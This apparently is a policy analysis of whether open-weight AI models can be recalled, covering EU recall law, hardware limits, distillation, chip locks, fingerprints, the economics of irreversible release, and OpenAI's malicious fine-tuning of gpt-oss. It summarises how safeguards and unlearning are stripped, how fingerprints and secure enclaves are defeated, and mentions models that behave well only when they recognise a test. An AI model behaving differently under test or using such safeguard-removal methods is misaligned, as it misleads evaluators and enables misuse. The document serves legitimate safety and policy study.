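Even a company willing to give up a model may struggle to do so. The two committees spent seven months examining how American firms use Chinese open-weight models, and published their report on 20 November 2026. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

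If Chinese models become entrenched as telecoms equipment did, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to the report described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). That estimate relies heavily on the telecoms comparison. For AI models themselves, the committees say replacement "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right, since one company might need months to replace a model it knows about, while finding all the models in use across the economy might take years.

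Copied models are hard to find because a developer can adapt one, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, pharmacists could identify the drug by the name on the bottle. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

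The committees want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress how hard removal will be. In some ways software is easier to replace than telecoms equipment, because there is no hardware to take down from towers. A company that reaches a model through a host can switch to another by changing a few lines of code and checking the results. Replacing a fine-tuned copy takes longer because it requires retraining. Companies could make either job faster by keeping good records and regularly testing a substitute before anyone orders a withdrawal.

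### The EU's power to order a recall

The European Commission can order a developer, as the provider of a general-purpose model, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. This power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which makes no exception for open-weight models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

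Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications, and a model is one of its components. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after the provider has made it available to "deployers", the people and organisations that use it.

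These definitions describe measures by their aim, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense without getting every copy back. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If the Commission applied the definition of recall to models, a hobbyist's copy at home would seem to fall outside it.

A provider of open weights that received such an order could delete its own download pages and ask Hugging Face, GitHub and the other main hosts to remove their copies. It could also end any agreements under which hosts offer the model, write to companies it knows are using it, and publish a safer replacement. Its power to force others to stop would depend partly on the licence it chose at release. Some popular open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, state that their permission is irrevocable, so a developer that used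 one has little basis for a copyright complaint against someone who keeps sharing the model.

National regulators in Europe can also order companies that build products with the model to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, even if the developer of the underlying model does not cooperate. A bank that built its customer service on a dangerous open-weight model would have to comply, but someone running the same weights anonymously would probably never receive an order. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the regulation of open-weight models in Europe and elsewhere, argues that existing frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

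### Hardware as a limit on use

Even without a recall order, hardware limits the use of copied weights. To answer at normal speed, a computer must hold the model's weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use, has 80 gigabytes of it. Kimi K3's file is 1,560 gigabytes, so holding it takes at least 20 H100s. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on. Six newer chips with 288 gigabytes each are enough, and they fit in one server, but such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars.

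A small model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4.5 bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes (8 billion × 4.5 / 8 = 4.5 billion bytes) and fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. K3's file is nearly 350 times as large. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A hosting ban would therefore restrict K3 much more than it would restrict the small model.

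The purchase price of hardware overstates the barrier, because people can rent it. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 20 cost $60 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford for a weekend. But renting restores a point of control, since the cloud company can check who the customer is and close the account. The company may still not know what the customer is running, because many cloud companies rent out bare machines and deliberately don't monitor how customers use them.

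A patient user can also do without fast memory. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights to produce each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If a model of K3's size used one weight in thirty, a computer reading those weights from a good solid-state drive at 7 gigabytes a second would need about 1,560 / 30 / 7 ≈ 7 seconds per token. A 500-word answer would take well over an hour. That is too slow for a chatbot, but it may be acceptable to someone who needs one answer and doesn't want a host to see the question.

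### How compression and distillation weaken the limit

Compression alone won't fit a model as large as K3 on a laptop. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its published file already uses about 4.5 bits for each, which leaves little room to shrink it further. At 2 bits per weight, it would take up 700 gigabytes and still need nine H100 chips. To fit into a laptop's 16 gigabytes, it would have to use less than a twentieth of a bit per weight.

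Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, gets around this. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, and in January 2025 the company also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. The version with 7 billion weights, about 1% as many, solved 55.5%, which is about 70% of R1's score. Mathematics may suit distillation unusually well, because a small model has less room for the broad factual knowledge that other tasks need.

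Only one group with enough hardware has to distil the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly says that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, but a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars. Someone could then distil the stripped model into a smaller version for people who lack the hardware to run the original.

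Distilling an open-weight model also leaves fewer traces than distilling a hosted one. Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges that three Chinese laboratories used to collect Claude's answers, because the exchanges went through its machines. A laboratory that runs its own copy of K3 can collect as many answers as its hardware allows, and Moonshot could not know. A hosting ban imposed a year after release might therefore cover the large model but miss small models distilled from it that kept much of what made it dangerous.

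### Locking weights to particular chips

Developers could try to keep a way to disable copies after handing them over. The most developed method locks the weights to approved chips. The developer distributes the weights only in encrypted form. The user's processor signs a report on its identity and the software it is running, using a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The developer's server checks the report and, if it passes, sends a decryption key that unlocks the weights inside a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. To disable the copy, the developer refuses to send the decryption key the next time.

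Nvidia's H100 already has a mode that protects data in this way. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that it slows most typical requests to language models by less than 7%. The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to recover secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. With those keys they could also fake the reports that Nvidia's protected mode relies on. A guarded data centre can keep such equipment away from its servers, but a thief or hostile government that has the server can attach it freely.

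Another approach is to train models that work properly only on hardware containing a secret key. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) did this with neural networks in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. Anyone could download the weights, but accuracy fell by 73% to 80% without the right hardware. The networks were small and much simpler than today's language models. The method also doesn't stop someone with approved hardware from misusing the model, unless the maker can disable that hardware remotely.

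Both approaches give up part of what makes open weights valuable. Researchers can't freely study weights they can't read, and companies can't fine-tune them without the developer's permission. A hospital that wanted to keep a model running whatever happened to its developer would have to rely on a key server. Chip locks are better seen as a way for customers to run a closed model on their own machines than as a way to recall open ones.

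### Licences that expire

A developer could also give users permission for a limited time. If the limit is only in the contract, it works on companies that fear a lawsuit. Technical enforcement requires something other than the weights to check the date, because a file of numbers can't prevent anyone from running it. The program that runs the model could contact the developer's server every month, or a protected chip could allow a fixed number of hours before it needed a new signed permit. The chip could do this without an internet connection, though it would need a clock or counter that its owner can't reset.

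Phone apps offer a realistic test of whether encryption protects models on other people's devices. Many apps contain small AI models, for instance to recognise faces, which their makers want to keep competitors from copying. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues (2021) analysed 46,753 popular apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, and the team extracted models from 66% of the rest using unsophisticated methods.

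Software that stops encrypted weights from working after a set date is vulnerable because it must decrypt the weights to use them. Better hardware makes the decrypted weights harder to reach, but the scheme has to hold against every user for as long as the model is dangerous. If one person saves a usable copy, they can share it, and that copy will never expire. A developer might get a few extra months of control this way, which could be useful if a fault is found soon after release. Developers would be unwise to publish a model on the assumption that every copy will stop working on schedule.

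### Fingerprints that trace a model's descendants

Fingerprints can help show where a model came from, though they don't disable anything. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. An investigator who suspects that a product contains the model, perhaps under another name, asks the product some of these questions. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each expected answer, and the chances were independent, five matches in a row would occur by accident once in ten billion tests (0.01^5).

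Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 such fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful. Investigators need many fingerprints because a question may no longer be secret once they have used it. The fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning, so they could help identify the renamed models that worry the House committees. A company could check its suppliers' products for a withdrawn model even if the suppliers had kept poor records.

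Fingerprints work much less well against someone who is trying to hide. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), some of the same researchers acted as a dishonest host and defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful to customers. In general, a host can detect or alter the unusual behaviour the test depends on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also finds fingerprints harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. An investigator must also be able to query the model, which is impossible if its owner runs it in private.

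### Which users these measures reach

The framework divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. An ordinary user who relies on a website or app loses access when the host obeys a withdrawal order. Some will look for another host or a small version that runs on a laptop, but many will settle for whatever model the website offers next. Established companies are also easy to reach, even if they employ excellent engineers, because they have known addresses, are audited and risk losses if they disobey. Most of their delay in complying comes from finding and replacing the model.

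A skilled developer can keep a copy of a small model and ignore the ban, but will probably have to rent machines to run one as large as K3. Professional teams can afford the rent, and they can produce the stripped and distilled versions that others use. A state agency can buy its own hardware, work under its own government's protection and take as long as it needs to attack the locks on its chips. None of these measures is likely to stop such an agency, but chip controls may limit how many copies it can run at once, which matters for an operation such as mass surveillance.

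People who intend harm are much more likely than other users to keep looking for a copy of a withdrawn model, though some, such as an unskilled fraudster who depends on a commercial host, may lose access along with everyone else. Suppose a withdrawn model has 10,000 users, of whom 100 want to do serious harm, and an order to hosts stops 20% of these 100 and 95% of the others. That leaves 80 dangerous users and 495 harmless ones, so the order has reduced the total number of users by 94% but the number of dangerous users by only 20%.

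The figures are invented, but they show why the same order can be well worth giving for one fault and nearly useless for another. If the model gives bad medical advice, harm falls roughly in proportion to use, so an order that removes 94% of users prevents most of it. If the danger is that a few people will use the model to build a weapon, most of the danger remains, and the order mainly hurts the 9,405 harmless users who lost access.

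## How the loss of withdrawal changes the standard of proof

A ban on hosting or a lock on chips may limit how far a dangerous model spreads, but neither gives a developer the control Merck had over Vioxx. A developer about to publish weights should therefore want better evidence of safety than one about to offer a hosted model. How much better depends on how valuable the power to withdraw would have been. Economists have studied versions of this problem since 1974, when two papers examined the irreversible destruction of natural landscapes.

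### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a natural area that someone wants to develop. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would approve the project if its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this rule leads to too much development if nobody can restore the land and people will later learn more about its value. Land preserved this year can still be developed next year, but nobody can reverse this year's development if next year's research shows that the land was worth more untouched.

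Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average and treat the average as certain. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often. The result holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on being cautious.

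Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists usually call this "quasi-option value", because "option value" already had another meaning. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that it can't exceed the value of the information. If a developer would learn nothing by delaying a release for a year, the delay has no option value, even if the release can't be undone.

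These results are clearest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that some of them need changing when an owner can develop part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours waiting in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one time to another. AI developers can also release a model in part, for instance by hosting it, so they have more choices than Arrow and Fisher's landowner.

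### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is deciding whether to release a model. The public gains 1 unit a year if the model is safe and loses 4 units a year if it is harmful. People will use it for five years, and if it is harmful, someone will notice after one year. The developer puts the chance that the model is harmful at p.

If the developer can withdraw the model, a harmful one does a single year's damage. Release is then better than never releasing if

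5(1 − p) > 4p

which means that p must be below 5/9, or about 56%. If the developer can't withdraw the model, a harmful one does five years' damage, and the condition becomes

5(1 − p) > 20p

so p must be below 20%. The developer needs to be at least 44% confident that the model is safe in the first case, and at least 80% confident in the second.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let B be the yearly benefit of a safe model, H the yearly cost of a harmful one, T the number of years people would use it, and t the number of years before withdrawal. Release pays if

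p / (1 − p) < (B / H) × (T / t)

The left side is the odds of harm. Without withdrawal, t equals T and the limit is B / H. Losing withdrawal divides the acceptable odds by T / t, which is five in the example. The severity of the harm changes both limits but not the ratio between their odds. If a harmful model did 400 units of harm a year instead of 4, the limits would be about 1.2% with withdrawal and 0.25% without it.

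The ratio depends on how quickly someone acts. If people took three years to notice the harm, the limit with withdrawal would fall from 56% to 29%, much closer to the 20% for a permanent release. Drugs are often withdrawn late, and Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of ten years from launch to withdrawal for those launched after 1960. If a drug would otherwise sell for 20 years, withdrawing it after ten only doubles the acceptable odds. The provider of a hosted model may be able to act within days, so it can have more to lose than a drug company by giving up withdrawal.

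Withdrawal is also worth less if developers sometimes withdraw safe models by mistake. If the developer wrongly withdraws a quarter of safe models after the first year, the average benefit of a safe model falls from 5 units to 4, and the limit falls from 56% to 50%.

### If an equivalent model is coming anyway

Now suppose that another developer will publish an equivalent, equally permanent model after one year, whatever the first developer does. From then on, the public will get the same benefits or suffer the same harm either way. The first release adds only one year of either, so it pays if

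(1 − p) > 4p

and the limit is 20%, with or without withdrawal. The power to withdraw adds nothing, because the second model arrives just as people notice the harm.

If the second model took three years to arrive, the limit would be 43% with withdrawal and still 20% without it. Withdrawal protects the public only from when someone notices the harm until an equivalent appears.

A wrong decision to publish also loses less if an equivalent model will appear soon. At p = 30%, publishing a model that people will use for five years loses 2.5 units on average, but only 0.5 if an equivalent is a year away. The limit on p stays at 20% because the expected benefits and harms shrink in the same proportion.

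### Waiting for better evidence

The limits above compare releasing a model with never releasing it. Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns the further possibility of deciding later. Suppose the chance of harm is 10%, comfortably below the limit for a permanent release. Publishing the weights at once is worth

5 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 2.5

But if a year of further testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, the developer could wait, publish only if it is, and still give the public four years of use. That is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Waiting is better even though immediate publication also passes the cost-benefit test.

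The answer changes if the developer can withdraw the model. Releasing it at once is then worth 5 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 4.1, which is more than waiting, because the public can use the model while people find out whether it is safe. A developer that can't withdraw the model has to learn as much as possible before releasing it.

Waiting helps only if the tests are informative. If the developer learned nothing from the year of testing, publishing afterwards would be worth 4 × 0.9 − 16 × 0.1 = 2.0, half a unit less than publishing at once. For waiting to be the better choice in this example, the tests must catch more than 31% of harmful models, assuming they never fail a safe one. That may be difficult, because current tests are poor guides to how AI models behave in use.

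### Hosting the model before publishing it

A developer can also learn by hosting the model before deciding whether to publish the weights. This form of staged release resembles the FDA's accelerated approval because, in both cases, early access depends partly on the power to end it.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of causing harm. Suppose also that hosting it provides 80% of the benefit of open weights, because some users need their own copy, and that a harmful model does as much damage per year when hosted as when its weights are open. The developer hosts the model for a year and publishes the weights if no harm appears. If harm does appear, the developer shuts the model down.

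If a year of hosting always reveals a harmful model, this plan is worth

0.7 × (0.8 + 4) − 0.3 × 4 = 2.16

If hosting reveals a harmful model only half the time, the other half go on to do four more years of damage, costing 16 units each. The plan is then worth

0.7 × 4.8 − 0.3 × (4 + 0.5 × 16) = −0.24

The break-even point is a 55% chance of revealing the harm. The developer could also keep the model hosted for all five years, with the same chance each year of discovering a harm it had missed. The table compares the choices.

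| Choice when the chance of harm is 30% | A year of hosting always reveals harm | A year of hosting reveals harm half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Host for a year, then publish if no harm appears | 2.16 | −0.24 |
| Host for all five years | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If hosting a model reliably shows what harm it would do once published, the best choice is to publish the weights after a year of hosting with no harm found, because users then get the full benefit of open weights. If hosting is unreliable evidence, continued hosting is better, because the developer can still act on a harm it discovers in the third or fourth year.

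A smaller trial would reduce the harm done while people are learning. With a tenth as many users in the hosted year, and so a tenth of the benefit and harm, the break-even point falls from 55% to 43%. But a smaller trial may also reveal less, because rare injuries are easy to miss in a small group of chatbot users, just as they are in a small group of patients.

Hosting is probably much better at revealing accidental faults than deliberate misuse of open weights. Patients and doctors can notice a model's bad medical advice while it is hosted. But if the model becomes dangerous only after someone fine-tunes away its refusals, a year of hosting behind the provider's filters may reveal almost nothing about that danger. A developer could therefore have a clean record from millions of hosted users and still fall short of the 55%.

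### When evidence builds up gradually

In the example, the developer makes one or two decisions. In practice evidence accumulates, and a regulator can approve a product, reject it or ask for more tests at any point. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analysed this process mathematically, and the journal *Management Science* published the final version in 2022. (The first author is Emeric Henry, not the Claude Henry who wrote about the Paris forests.)

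In this model of regulation, a product is either good or bad, and the regulator starts with an estimate of the chance that it is good. Before approval, testing costs money and produces a noisy signal that tends to rise for a good product and fall for a bad one. After approval, the public gains a fixed amount per year from a good product and loses a fixed amount from a bad one. Evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but people are exposed to a possibly bad product in the meantime. The regulator can withdraw the product at any time but can't bring it back.

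The best policy has three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. The regulator rejects the product if the probability falls to a low level, s, and approves it if the probability rises to a high level, S. After approval, it withdraws the product if the probability falls to z.

When withdrawal costs nothing, the withdrawal threshold z lies between the rejection threshold s and the approval threshold S. The regulator may therefore leave a product on the market on evidence that would require more testing if the product were new. It may even tolerate a product whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, because further use could show that the product is good.

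An appendix to the 2018 version adds a fixed cost of withdrawal, K. In the notation of the earlier example, with r for the yearly discount rate, the regulator withdraws a product when the odds that it is good fall to

z / (1 − z) = k × (H − rK) / (B + rK)

Here k is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shrinks as learning on the market gets faster. A regulator who expects to learn quickly can wait a little longer for the answer.

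Suppose B = 1, H = 4, r = 10% and k = 1/2. If withdrawal is free, the regulator withdraws the product when the odds fall to 2, meaning a 33% chance that the product is bad. If withdrawal costs 20 units, the regulator waits until that chance reaches 75%. If it costs 40, the regulator never withdraws the product, because 40 is the discounted cost of leaving a bad product on the market forever.

Henry and colleagues prove that a higher cost of withdrawal raises both cut-offs before approval. The regulator demands stronger evidence before approving a product because it has a weaker remedy for mistakes. It also gives up on doubtful products sooner, because approval is worth less and further testing is less likely to be worthwhile. If the cost is high enough to rule out withdrawal, the regulator faces the problem that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s: how much evidence to collect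 before making an irreversible decision.

Once strangers have copied a model's weights, no payment would achieve a full withdrawal, so the case in which withdrawal is impossible applies. The proof supports the claim that developers and regulators should ask for more evidence before weights are published. How much more depends on the benefits, the harms, the cost of testing and the speed of learning, and the proof gives no single figure.

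Henry and colleagues call review beforehand the natural tool where withdrawal is very costly, and give oil drilling in sensitive areas, genetically modified organisms and company mergers as examples. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen a merger case. Regulators learn more about a merger's effects after the companies have combined, but separating them is expensive. A regulator that allows a developer to publish weights has little choice about whether to make such a promise, since reopening the case later would leave the copies in place.

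### What happens when firms do the testing

The analysis so far has the regulator making every decision, but firms decide whether to develop and test a product, and they respond to the rules they expect to face. Henry and colleagues assume that a firm earns the same amount whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would start selling immediately and never stop.

The regulator can influence the firm by making it pay for harm (liability), ordering withdrawals, or controlling both approval and withdrawal. The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm keeps most of the benefit, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal standards it would choose if it ran everything itself, and use liability to discourage too much testing of poor prospects. If most of the benefit goes to others, the firm has too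 little reason to do the research, so the regulator should drop liability and make both standards somewhat easier to meet.

That second result complicates the case for a stricter standard for open weights. A developer that gives its model away may receive only a small part of the benefit, with the rest going to researchers, small firms and ordinary users. By this reasoning, a standard that would be ideal once a model exists could be so strict that nobody develops the model.

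The two results are compatible, because losing withdrawal raises the ideal standard, while a large benefit to others is a reason to set the actual standard somewhat below the ideal. Henry and colleagues don't calculate the combined effect, because they analyse the cost of withdrawal only for a regulator who makes every decision. But the 2018 version covers a regulator who controls approval but has to accept that the firm will never withdraw. If firms keep enough of the benefit, the regulator can be tougher than it would be with full control. If they keep very little, the best standard also depends on how promising the product looked before testing.

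If a government subsidized part of the testing, it could keep a demanding standard of proof without discouraging as much useful research. Henry and colleagues expect stricter approval in industries where research subsidies are common, such as pharmaceuticals.

Some of the economists' assumptions fit AI models poorly. They assume that the product is fixed, but people can fine-tune published weights into something the developer never tested. They also assume that a bad product does the same amount of harm every year, but a model's yearly harm can grow as copies multiply. Both differences strengthen the case for caution. However, the analysis leaves out rivals who might release an equivalent product, and such a release would make caution less useful. It also assumes a regulator who wants what is best for the public, though the economists acknowledge that the industry can sometimes capture its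 regulator.

### Harm that strikes at once

Withdrawal is most useful when harm builds up over time, as it did with Vioxx. If a harmful model instead does all 20 units of its damage in one event, before anyone can react, shutting it down afterwards prevents none of that damage. Release is then worthwhile only if 5(1 − p) > 20p, so p must be below 20% even for a hosted model.

Henry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix about products whose harm arrives as a single event. The longer a product goes without the event, the more confident everyone becomes that it is good. The event proves that the product is bad, so the regulator withdraws it immediately. The regulator therefore doesn't have to decide how much bad news should trigger a withdrawal, and the important choice is how much evidence to require before approval.

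If someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe within days of release, its developer should apply nearly the same standard of proof to hosting it as to publishing its weights, because withdrawal might come too late. Withdrawal would still help if smaller incidents gave a warning first, or if the first catastrophe left time to prevent a second. It is more useful for a model that helps with fraud, because the fraud continues month after month and withdrawing the model sooner prevents more of it.

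### Delay has permanent costs too

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) describes a precautionary principle under which society gives up some benefits to keep things as they are and stay flexible while it learns more. For an AI model, people go without the model's benefits while they wait.

Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. If a developer publishes a safe model a year late, the public never gets back that year of use. A patient may die during that year because a doctor missed a diagnosis the model would have helped them make.

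Sunstein separates two meanings of irreversibility. The first is a loss of flexibility. Only releasing the weights is irreversible in this sense, because a developer who waits can still publish them later but can't take them back once they are published. The second is a loss that is serious because nothing can replace what was lost. Releasing and waiting can both lead to such losses, since people can die because a model was harmful or because a useful one came too late to save them.

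In an article on the precautionary principle, Sunstein argues that guarding against every risk would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. The irreversibility of a release therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer should wait. The decision also depends on the size of the losses from releasing and from waiting, and on the chance of learning something during the delay.

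The invented example includes the value lost through delay, but assumes that every year of use is worth the same. Suppose an epidemic makes the model worth 6 units in its first year if it is safe, and 1 unit in each later year. At a 10% chance of harm, publishing at once is worth 10 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 7, while waiting a year for a perfect test is worth only 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The developer should therefore publish immediately, even though the release is permanent. Henry and colleagues similarly conclude that the large benefits of COVID-19 vaccines to society favoured approving them earlier and learning more afterwards. But regulators who approve a vaccine can still stop its use in new patients, so releasing something that cannot be withdrawn equally early would require a worse epidemic or better evidence.

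### Why a stricter standard need not be a ban

A model that falls short of the standard today may meet it later. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe adopting a new technology as a choice between acting now and deferring the decision. Similarly, in the analysis by Henry and colleagues, a product between the cut-offs for rejection and approval stays in testing.

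Return to the model with a 30% chance of harm, which is too high for publication under the 20% limit. Suppose there is a quick test that safe models always pass and harmful models pass half the time. If the model passes, the chance of harm falls to

0.15 / (0.70 + 0.15) ≈ 18%

and the developer can publish it. If harmful models pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of harm only to about 26%, which is still too high. The test has to catch at least 42% of harmful models to make publication worthwhile.

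Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome, and want regulators to consider how people would respond to the danger. A standard based on the probability of harm can take evidence of those responses into account. But if no available test can catch at least 42% of harmful models, the standard will block publication of this model until one can, even without a formal ban on open weights. This is a realistic possibility because some models behave well only when they recognise a test.

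Even then, the developer can still give the public access by hosting the model. If hosting provides 0.8 of the benefit and withdrawal comes after one year, hosting is worthwhile when 4(1 − p) > 4p, which means the chance of harm must be below 50%. The same model's 30% chance of harm is too high for publishing but well within the limit for hosting.

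## What must be judged before release, and by whom

A limit of 20% for publishing or 50% for hosting helps only a developer that can estimate the chance of harm. For published weights, this means estimating what other people will do to the model, because the developer can't correct anything afterwards.

The provider of a hosted model can reasonably test the product its customers will use, complete with refusals, filters and account monitoring. It will keep those safeguards in place, and it can respond if users find a way around them. A developer of open weights should assume four things instead:

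- Someone will remove the safeguards.
- Someone will train the model further for a harmful purpose.
- Someone will connect it to better tools, such as search engines, hacking software or programs that let it work through long tasks alone.
- Nobody will monitor its use, so an attacker can keep trying.

Only one capable person needs to do these things, since they can publish the result for everyone else. They also have plenty of time. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone discovers how to bring out a dangerous ability the developer missed, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The provider of a hosted model could shut it down after the discovery, but a developer of open weights has to account for the full 41% risk when deciding whether to publish.

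Tests of the model as shipped therefore give only a lower limit on the danger. Casper and colleagues list changes besides fine-tuning that can weaken a model's safety, including deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model and compressing it. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Users can also weaken a model's safety without meaning to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals.

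### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning". The paper assumes an attacker who has expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who can collect specialised data but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

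The team first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

They then trained the model in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and questions from public and internal datasets. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at this task. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, security software and a browser that blocked websites with published solutions.

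The team compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Training made the largest difference in biology. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on a set of detailed questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure what it knew. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as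 o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

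The team fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to the other open-weight models in the comparison. This probably understated the other models' abilities and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release it.

A more serious doubt is whether the team found the most that gpt-oss could do. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker making that many attempts on a live network would probably be detected, but someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could go unnoticed. The team also used 2025 training methods, and an attacker can apply later ones to the same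 weights.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to publish the model. It designed most of the tests, set the danger threshold and judged the results. SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence on biology, but OpenAI made the decision.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test could try to make it harder to misuse, but defences added after training have a poor record. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack these defences, even the best last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning,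 where a step is one small adjustment to the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning the material at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small AI classifier late in training to put harmless biology documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

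The team tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They had to clean up the test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder of two question formats, and their general abilities showed no decline.

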